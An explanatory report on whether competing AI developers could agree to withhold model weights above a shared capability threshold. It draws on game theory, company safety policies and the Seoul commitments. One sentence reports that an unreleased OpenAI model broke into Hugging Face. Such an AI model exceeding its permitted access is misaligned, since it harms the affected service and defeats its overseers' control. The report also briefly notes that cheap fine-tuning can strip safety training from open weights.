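# Industry Agreements Among AI Developers to Jointly Withhold Model Weights Above a Capability Threshold

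## What joint withholding of model weights means

The weights of an AI model like the one behind ChatGPT are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored as files, and anyone who has the files can run and modify the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, while others keep them private and sell access to the models instead.

Joint withholding is an agreement among competing developers not to publish the weights of any model that passes a shared capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability in a field such as cyberattack or biology. The case for it is that nobody can take back published weights, and that one developer's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model a month later.

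### Open-weight release

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter defending such models, adds that users can inspect and modify them and run them on their own machines. These models are often called "open source", a term that overstates what developers release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most releases leave out the training data and training pipeline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

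*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of options for a developer, from keeping a model for internal use, to offering it through a website, to selling access through an API (an interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the developer's servers), to publishing the weights for anyone to download. Withholding, as used here, rules out only the last option, so a developer that withholds weights may still have millions of paying customers.

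### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use, limit request rates, cut off abusive customers, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over every downloaded copy.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that, by the paper's count, had over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better one,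 but it could not have made anyone switch.

Hosting sites can delete a model's page. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removal is a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Users who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. If the developer supplies filters with the model, the user can switch them off. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training, called fine-tuning, can remove them. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed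 the protections that developers had built against it. Tse and colleagues report that an attacker can make the model produce the examples itself. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

However, fine-tuning cannot give a model knowledge that was left out of its training, or at least not easily. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous material out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted tampering much better than models patched after training. Casper and colleagues estimate that the filtering took under 1% of the computation used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work, and they doubt that it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two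 require largely the same knowledge. Filtering also does not help when the user gives the model the missing information at the time of use. It may be a partial way around the problem for biology, but it looks much less promising for cyberattacks.

The permanence of a release matters more for some models than for others. Tse and colleagues point out that only well-resourced groups can run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models, although one such group can strip the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. A release that only matches what people can already get cheaply adds little risk, but these small additions accumulate over successive releases because each one is permanent.

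Withholding is appealing because, unlike release, it can be reversed. A developer that keeps weights private this year can publish them next year if withholding proves to be a mistake. In the meantime, it gives up the benefits of openness, which lets outside researchers examine the model, lets hospitals or banks run it without sending data away, and makes access cheaper for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Tse and colleagues cite it, allows that these benefits may outweigh the added risk.

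### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. On 1 September, Mozilla found that the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, were closed, and that the next four were open and about four months behind. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November, all available only through an API.

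Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. American developers also release open-weight models, including Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling models in 2026. *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (UA.News) cites an early December CNBC report on Amazon's first open-weight model and Nvidia's plans for more of its own.

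Companies differ in whether they publish model weights, and some publish the weights of certain models while withholding others. Alibaba publishes Qwen3.8 but sells Qwen4-Max only through an API. OpenAI published gpt-oss but withholds the weights of its flagship models. Below, "closed developer" means a company that sells its strongest models without publishing their weights, and "open-weight developer" means one whose business or mission depends on publishing weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that only they hold, while Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips.

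### Withholding, refusing to sell and pausing

Three kinds of restraint were in the news in the autumn of 2026, and commentary tends to run them together.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on more capable successors. Both measures slow development but do not restrict publication, and Anthropic kept selling Claude Fable 5.2 throughout.

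In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Customers could not buy it in any form. A developer can also sell a model but restrict who can buy it. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes.

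Withholding weights is a narrower restraint than halting development or sales, since both can continue. Closed developers already withhold their weights, but for an open-weight developer it may come close to a refusal to sell, because many of its customers chose it in order to run the model themselves. Withholding can also be temporary. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

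### One developer's policy, parallel conduct and joint agreement

The clearest example of a developer's own policy is also the most recent. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, until then known for publishing its models, set out conditions for doing so. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

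- L1 is for a model less capable in the field than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights after the usual safety evaluation.
- L2 is for a model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier models that other developers offer through controlled channels. It needs extra risk analysis, strict mitigation and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
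- L3 is for a model at or beyond that frontier. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its evaluation shows, on record, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red line.

DeepSeek decides whether to release weights separately from whether to offer hosted access, so approving a model for its website or API does not approve it for download, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes. DeepSeek has not closed any particular model, and it reaffirmed its commitment to open weights.

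DeepSeek can change all of this on its own. Other developers can likewise change their safety frameworks, the documents in which each sets its capability thresholds and what it will do at each. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve of these frameworks, from Anthropic's to Nvidia's, and all twelve include a procedure for updating the policy. DeepSeek's tiers do depend on its rivals' releases, though not through any promise between the companies. The first two tiers are defined relative to the strongest existing open-weight model, so if a competitor publishes a stronger one, a model that DeepSeek would have placed in L2 may drop to L1.

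Parallel conduct means competitors acting alike without having agreed to. Closed developers' practice of keeping their flagship models private fits this definition, and each has a sufficient commercial reason to do it. On the public evidence, the events of 30 November also fit, when OpenAI's leaders called for limits on superintelligent systems within hours of Anthropic's announcement. Companies can also share an opinion without having an agreement. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a shared position between the two companies, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Similar policies can also come from similar advice. DeepSeek writes in its policy that the question is seldom whether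 to release a model but through which channel and on what conditions, and Tse and colleagues had written nearly the same thing a month earlier.

In a joint agreement, each developer promises to withhold model weights above a capability threshold in return for the same promise from the others. If one publishes such weights anyway, it breaks the agreement, and the others may consider themselves released from it. By contrast, a developer that abandons its own policy has to explain itself to its users and critics. If developers are withholding weights in parallel without having agreed to, one that starts publishing breaks no commitment.

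A search of public sources up to early December 2026 found no agreement among competitors to withhold weights above a shared capability threshold. The closest examples are the voluntary pledges that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, industry bodies that share safety practices, and the 2026 talks on pacing AI development. Six companies did sign a single text, the White House accord of 29 September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls and audits, with no rule on publishing weights among them.

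### The parts an agreement would need

A working agreement would need at least eight parts, which the following sections examine.

1. Parties. The agreement has to include developers that would otherwise publish. Closed developers alone would be promising to do what they already do. At Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the only Chinese signatory was Zhipu, the company now called Z.AI.

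2. A line. All parties have to accept the same capability threshold. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet articulated thresholds specific to open-weight models, and they argue that these may have to sit lower than for closed ones.

3. A test for the line. It has to measure what a downloader could get out of the model, which means testing without the developer's filters and after hostile fine-tuning. DeepSeek's policy already provides for the former.

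4. A trigger. Somebody has to declare that a model is over the line, and the agreement has to settle who that is and whether the duty to withhold begins with the declaration or earlier, while testing is still under way. Without a trigger, a developer could avoid the duty by not running the test.

5. Verification. Publication is easy to see, so the difficulty lies in checking the test results beforehand. DeepSeek has gone some way towards outside checks: 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that it commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro-0813 model independently, and that Concordia AI published the result on 25 November.

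6. A penalty. It can only deter, because no fine or expulsion brings the weights back.

7. An end condition. The promise might lapse on a date, when an outsider publishes an equally capable model, or when defences have improved. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) takes the last approach for the company's own releases, which are to become more open as the surrounding defences mature.

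8. Legal cover. Competitors who agree to keep a product off the market invite antitrust action. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that the authorities might treat a jointly agreed slowdown as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. The leading laboratories also want a safe harbor, a legal provision that would shield them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. In Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the proposed price for that protection is the opposite of withholding: laboratories that claim it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

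## Why developers join and why they defect

A promise to withhold weights above a capability threshold would cost some developers almost nothing and others much of their business. This difference largely determines who would sign and who would later be tempted to publish their weights anyway.

### What the promise costs each developer

A closed developer that signs can keep selling access to its models as before and gives up only the option of releasing their weights later. It may even gain if rivals also withhold their weights, because a rival's free model limits what it can charge, and a serious attack carried out with anyone's model could bring regulation on the whole industry.

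An open-weight developer that signs can't release the weights of models above the threshold, and many of its customers would go elsewhere. If the threshold is well above anything it will build in the next two years, it loses little by signing, and it can keep publishing weaker models in any case. Its losses begin when its best model crosses the threshold, which is also when the other parties most need it to comply.

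Suppose a closed developer earns 20 a year while an open-weight rival publishes its best model, and 26 when the rival withholds it. The open-weight developer earns 12 if it publishes and 8 if it withholds. Withholding raises their combined earnings from 32 to 34, but the open-weight developer loses 4, so it has no reason to agree. If the closed developer paid it 5, both would earn more than they would without an agreement.

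Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, note in a footnote to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that cooperation that creates more total value but leaves one party worse off is more likely if the parties can redistribute the gains. Developers that benefit from a withholding agreement could compensate those that lose with cash, computing capacity, or a share of revenue from selling the withheld model through an API. But any such payment would add to the agreement's antitrust risk.

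### Why firms publish weights

Training a capable model is expensive, so a company that gives one away usually expects something back.

One motive for releasing weights is adoption. Anyone can try a downloadable model without an account or a per-request fee. Programmers build tools around it and adapt it to their own work, and some later buy hosting, support or a stronger model from the same company.

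Another motive is catching up. A developer with the fifth-best model cannot charge much for access to it, but it can offer customers a copy to keep, which the leaders do not. This fits Mozilla's finding that the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. The motive weakens as a company catches up. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max may be an example, though a company can have several reasons for keeping its best model closed.

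Other companies publish open models to sell something else, as Nvidia does with its chips. Cloud companies earn money when customers rent their servers to run a free model. These firms would lose less from a pact than a company that depends on its open models for income, because some of the lost demand would move to closed models, which also need chips and data centres.

For some developers openness is the mission itself, and a payment like the one above would not persuade them.

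Companies that release model weights to win users or catch up with competitors have the strongest reasons to break a pact. A company gains more by breaking the pact when the others keep it, because the only downloadable model at that level gets far more attention than one of many.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Each developer may prefer to publish its model weights even when all of them would be better off if everyone withheld. Askell and colleagues model this kind of problem for safety spending. Two companies each choose whether to cooperate, by keeping their investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, or to defect, by letting it fall. The model also applies to weights if cooperating means withholding them and defecting means publishing them.

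Each company faces four possible outcomes. Call its payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates while the other defects, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating. Cooperating is rational if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The left side is what the developer expects from withholding, and the right side is what it expects from publishing. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only one of them differs between the two games.

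| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both withhold (*a*) | 10 | 10 |
| It withholds, the rival publishes (*b*) | 2 | 2 |
| It publishes, the rival withholds (*c*) | 25 | 9 |
| Both publish (*d*) | 8 | 8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that thinks its rival will withhold with probability *p* expects a payoff of 2 + 8*p* from withholding and 8 + 17*p* from publishing. Publishing is better for every value of *p*, so both developers publish and each gets 8. If both had withheld, each would have gotten 10.

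In the assurance game (also called a stag hunt), a developer that publishes alone gets 9, slightly less than it gets when both withhold, perhaps because it fears what people will do with its model or expects to lose customers. If *p* is the probability that the other developer withholds, publishing is now worth 8 + *p*, and withholding is better when *p* is above 6/7. So two developers that would both rather withhold will still publish unless each is at least about 86% sure that the other will withhold.

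The two games need different remedies. In an assurance game, reliable information that a rival will withhold is enough to persuade a developer to withhold too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information encourages the developer to publish, because publishing gains it 15 if the rival withholds, compared with 6 if the rival also publishes. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty, helps there. Askell and colleagues note that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, a type of assurance game, but the reverse is not true.

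They list five things that make cooperation more likely: greater confidence that others will cooperate (a higher *p*), a larger expected payoff from mutual cooperation (a higher *a*), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher *b*), a smaller gain from defecting alone (a lower *c*), and a worse expected outcome if everyone defects (a lower *d*). In the assurance game above, raising *b* from 2 to 6 lowers the confidence a developer needs from 86% to 67%. A company with a large cloud business would lose less by being the only one to withhold weights, so it can join with less confidence that others will cooperate than a start-up with one product would need.

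Despite its title, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from the summer of 2026, reports on people who are describing an assurance game, in which each side would slow down if the others did. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They accept that no laboratory can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic has taken the same position as a company. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

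Felstead himself is less optimistic and sees "huge incentives" for participants to defect and gain market power. He points to a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands signed it, but no laboratory paused. He argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. That explanation fits the assurance game, but laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma would also have ignored the letter, so the episode is consistent with both.

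All of this evidence concerns the pace of development, where restraint would require real sacrifices from closed developers. When the agreement covers weights, a closed developer is in neither game, since withholding is its best choice whatever its rivals do. An open-weight developer's position is probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because it has so much to gain by being the only one to publish.

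This leaves closed developers with little to bargain with. In an ordinary agreement, each party can threaten to stop cooperating if the other does, but a closed developer that published its own flagship model in retaliation would mainly hurt itself. To get a real promise from an open-weight rival, it would have to give up something itself, such as by limiting its own training or sales of its most dangerous models. Trading one form of restraint for another seems a more plausible bargain than identical promises from companies in such different positions.

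Askell and colleagues model companies as pure profit-seekers to study a pessimistic case, and they warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. They acknowledge that their model treats cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can invest in safety to different degrees, and that it assumes a first-mover advantage. They add that this advantage may not exist, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research and sometimes do better.

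### When repeated dealings hold the promise together

Developers release new models several times a year, so a company that breaks a promise has to deal with the same rivals afterwards. Askell and colleagues observe that cooperation problems are generally easier to solve when they recur, because early cooperation builds trust and the threat of retaliation discourages betrayal.

To derive the condition, suppose every developer withholds its weights until one publishes, after which all publish permanently. Let *C* be a developer's yearly payoff while the pact holds, *D* its payoff in the year it defects, and *P* its yearly payoff during the punishment that follows. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value the developer places on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now.

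- If it keeps the promise for good, it receives C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C / (1 − δ).
- If it defects now, it receives D + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above (C = 10, D = 25, P = 8), the threshold discount factor is 15/17, or about 0.88. A developer with a discount factor of 0.90 gets 100 by cooperating and 97 by defecting, so it withholds its weights. At 0.85 it gets about 67 by cooperating and 70 by defecting, so it publishes them.

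The threshold discount factor of 0.88 corresponds to a discount rate of about 13% a year. An established company that discounts at 10% has a factor of 0.91 and would stay in the pact. But if the same company also sees a 5% chance each year that the pact will collapse for some other reason, its effective factor falls to 0.86 and it would defect. Start-ups that must raise money every year probably discount the future much more steeply.

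The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs, as these illustrative cases show:

| Case | C | D | P | Lowest δ that sustains the pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 25 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Harsher punishment | 10 | 25 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Smaller gain from publishing alone | 10 | 15 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Punishment barely worse than the pact | 10 | 25 | 9.5 | 0.97 |
| Developer prefers a world where everyone publishes | 10 | 25 | 12 | None (the formula gives 1.15) |

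The last case may describe many open-weight developers. For them, the punishment for defecting is a return to the market in which they built their business. Such a developer might still sign, perhaps under political pressure or to look responsible, but the threat that the pact will end would not keep it from publishing. Deterring it would require a penalty separate from the pact's collapse, such as a fine or the loss of something it values.

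The threat of retaliation may also be less credible among AI developers than in a price-fixing cartel. Cartel members punish a cheat by cutting prices, which benefits customers, but developers who punish a defector by publishing dangerous weights of their own harm the public. The remaining parties might therefore reasonably decide to keep withholding, and a defector who foresees this has less to fear.

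Repetition also stops encouraging restraint if everyone knows which round is last. If the pact lapses on a fixed date, nobody loses future cooperation by publishing in the final year. Since each party expects the others to publish then, it has no reason to hold back the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An end condition that nobody can date in advance, such as one tied to the state of defences, avoids this. Very fast progress creates a similar difficulty. Askell and colleagues remark that in such conditions responsible development may resemble a single round more than a repeated game. A company that believes its next release will settle the market has little reason to care about its reputation afterwards.

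### Ten developers and the weakest link

A pact holds only if every member keeps it. Suppose that ten developers sign and that each has a 95% chance of keeping the promise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over three years it falls to about 21%. For a 95% chance that all ten keep the promise for one year, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

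Unlike most joint efforts, an agreement to withhold model weights can fail because of a single defector. If ten developers agree and one publishes its model, everyone who can run it gains the dangerous capability, and the restraint of the other nine adds little at that level of capability. If ten factories agree to cut pollution and one cheats, the public still gets nine-tenths of the benefit. Economists call the developers' case a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on the least reliable member.

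The figure of 0.60 assumes that developers decide independently, which is doubtful. They face the same investors, governments and news, so their decisions to stay or leave would tend to coincide. If each still has a 5% chance of defecting, the chance that all ten comply is between 50% (if no two ever defect in the same year) and 95% (if they all defect together or not at all). Contagion, in which one company's defection persuades others to leave, would raise each developer's chance of defecting above 5%.

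Developers also differ in how likely they are to comply. If seven closed developers each keep the promise with a probability of 0.999, and three open-weight developers each keep it with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all ten comply is about 0.72. Nearly all of the risk comes from the three open-weight developers. Adding seven more closed developers would make the pact look much broader but barely change that figure.

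A pact that eventually fails can still be worth having. If ten members each have a 0.95 chance of staying in the pact every year, the first defection comes after 2.5 years on average. If the alternative was publication within months, two years of delay is a large gain. The pact's value then depends on what people do during the delay, when defenders could repair software or prepare for misuse.

### Easy to detect, impossible to undo

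Whether cooperation lasts in the repeated game depends on how quickly the other developers notice a defection. A cartel member can cheat for years through secret price cuts, but a published model is visible within hours because its developer wants people to find it.

Speed of detection changes the arithmetic. If a defector collects *D* for *n* years before punishment begins, the condition becomes

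δⁿ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

If detection takes one year, the starting case needs a discount factor of 0.88, and if it takes two years, it needs 0.94. Immediate detection therefore makes a pact on weights easier to sustain than a pact to pause training. Under a pause, Felstead points out, each laboratory would have to verify that the others had actually stopped, which is technically difficult.

Quick detection is a limited deterrent because punishment can still be slow. Users keep the copies of the model they have downloaded, and the tools they have built around it keep them loyal to its developer. A defector may therefore go on collecting most of its gain for years after its defection is known, just as it would if it were caught late.

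The permanence of publication affects the public more than the defector. If a company breaks an agreement to limit sales, it can stop selling, and the harm mostly stops. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a penalty can only deter publication and has to be credible beforehand. In the starting case, a fine of more than 15 that was certain to be imposed would deter a single defection even without repeated play. If the chance of catching and fining the defector were only one in two, the fine would have to exceed 30. Near-certain detection keeps the necessary fine low, provided that an authority has the power to collect it.

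Some breaches would be harder to judge. A company could let weights leak and call it theft, or test its model half-heartedly, conclude that it falls below the threshold, and publish in apparent good faith. Askell and colleagues note that a company can defect without intending to, and warn that without clear terms there may be no bright line for other companies to respond to. They also mention the usual advice for repeated games, which is to be somewhat forgiving so that one mistake does not set off a cycle of distrust. Forgiveness is reasonable when a company withheld too little information or tested badly, but it is hard to apply to published weights, since a mistaken release does the same damage as a deliberate one and may make the threshold pointless.

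### Commitments that depend on rivals

Developers have already written some of this reasoning into their own policies. An early example is a 2018 OpenAI statement, quoted by Askell and colleagues. OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met that description.

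Anthropic's policy has moved from an unconditional promise towards a conditional one. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a promise to pause if the company could not put those measures in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

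The change was less abrupt than it looked. The blog post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the rewrite and presented as its author's personal views, says that earlier versions of the policy already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026. In it, the company gives a collective action problem as its reason for rewriting the policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

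- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for their safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so.
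- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises make sense in the games above. A company with a long lead loses little by waiting, and a company whose rivals are all careful has the assurance it needs to wait. But Anthropic promises no delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor. That is also the most likely case, since a single careless competitor is enough to create it. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations outside the list, and its later decision to hold back pre-training shows that it sometimes accepts a disadvantage without a matching promise from its rivals.

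If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors pose similar risks, it must say what it knows about their capabilities and protections. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The changelog records no change to the three commitments since February, although Anthropic has twice revised the threshold at which a model counts as highly capable.

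Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to first rigorously confirming that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, assessing that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keeping its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this passage.

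Anthropic can therefore be required to do more when its rivals are careful, while OpenAI can do less if one rival is careless. Neither rule mentions publishing weights, but an open-weight release above a danger threshold is about the clearest example of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, because the developer cannot enforce safeguards on downloaded copies. One such release could loosen the rules for a competitor that keeps its own weights private.

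OpenAI's clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face and its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattack. News searches up to early December 2026 found no replacement text, so the 2025 wording appears to stand. OpenAI has meanwhile asked for the kind of assurance that its own clause lacks. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that OpenAI recalled suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, but it did not say how anyone would enforce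 them.

How a developer measures risk also affects how far one defection spreads. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes two baselines. A developer can judge a model against a static historical standard or by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Marginal risk is the more realistic guide for a single company, since withholding a model that anyone can match elsewhere achieves little. In a pact, however, it lets one breach undo the threshold for every member, because the next developer can publish an equal model and correctly claim that it adds almost no risk. DeepSeek's lowest tier has this weakness, because it rises with the strongest open-weight model on the market. A static threshold would still bind the remaining members after the first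 breach, but they would be giving up sales to withhold something the public already has.

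## What the Seoul commitments require of open-weight release

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments probably come closer to a rule against dangerous releases than any other pledge that rival developers have signed together. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. The text never mentions open-weight models, so its requirements for a developer that publishes weights depend on the meaning of a few general words, above all "deploy".

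### What the signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in full. Signatories undertake to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Eight numbered paragraphs follow:

- I, risk assessment. Each company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where the company will deploy it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.
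- II, thresholds. Each sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models come. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate.
- III, mitigations. Each explains how it will keep risks within its thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
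- IV, stopping. Each continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
- V, improvement. Each keeps investing in its ability to do all this, and monitors whether its mitigations are still adequate.
- VI, accountability. Each assigns roles and resources for keeping the promises, and reviews its internal governance.
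- VII, transparency. Each publishes how it carries out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share the sensitive details with trusted actors.
- VIII, outsiders. Each explains how governments, academics and the public take part in its assessments, "if at all".

The thresholds in paragraph II are thresholds of risk, and a company may base them on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment setting. A very capable model can therefore stay below the threshold because its safeguards are good. Under a withholding pact, a model's capabilities alone would trigger the duty to withhold its weights.

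The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Read strictly, this definition excludes nearly every open-weight model, since even the best trail the leading closed models. A model would also stop being covered as soon as newer ones overtook it, though it would be no less dangerous. The signatories probably meant something looser, since several of them have never had a model among the most advanced.

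### Whether publishing weights counts as deploying

The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments", but not "deploy". If publishing weights counts as deployment, paragraph IV forbids a signatory from publishing the weights of a model whose risk it cannot keep below its own threshold. Otherwise, a signatory could refuse to sell such a model and still post its weights for download.

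Companies that publish weights often use the word "deploy" for what their customers do. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Meta's Nick Clegg said that the company had released safety tools so that developers using its models could "deploy them safely". Mistral, a French open-weight developer, told Axios that with its models "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). If deploying is something only the downloader does, the promise not to deploy would concern only the downloader, who has not signed the commitments.

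The broader reading is more convincing. Under Paragraph I, companies should consider foreseeable misuse, and it is foreseeable that people will misuse a dangerous model that anyone can download. If publication were exempt, the strictest promise would cover sales, which a company can stop, but not the one kind of release it can never reverse. Open-weight developers also signed. In the same press release, the chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said it was "committed to open source its large language models". She apparently saw no conflict with the commitments, but it would be odd if they did not cover her institute's main way of releasing models.

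The narrow reading of "deploy" also gives a company less freedom than it seems to. The thresholds cover risks "posed by a model or system", whoever is running it. If downloads would push those risks over a threshold, paragraph IV requires the company to stop developing the model further, whatever "deploy" means. To avoid this, the company would have to argue that harm done by downloaders is not a risk posed by its model, which is hard to reconcile with the wording on misuse.

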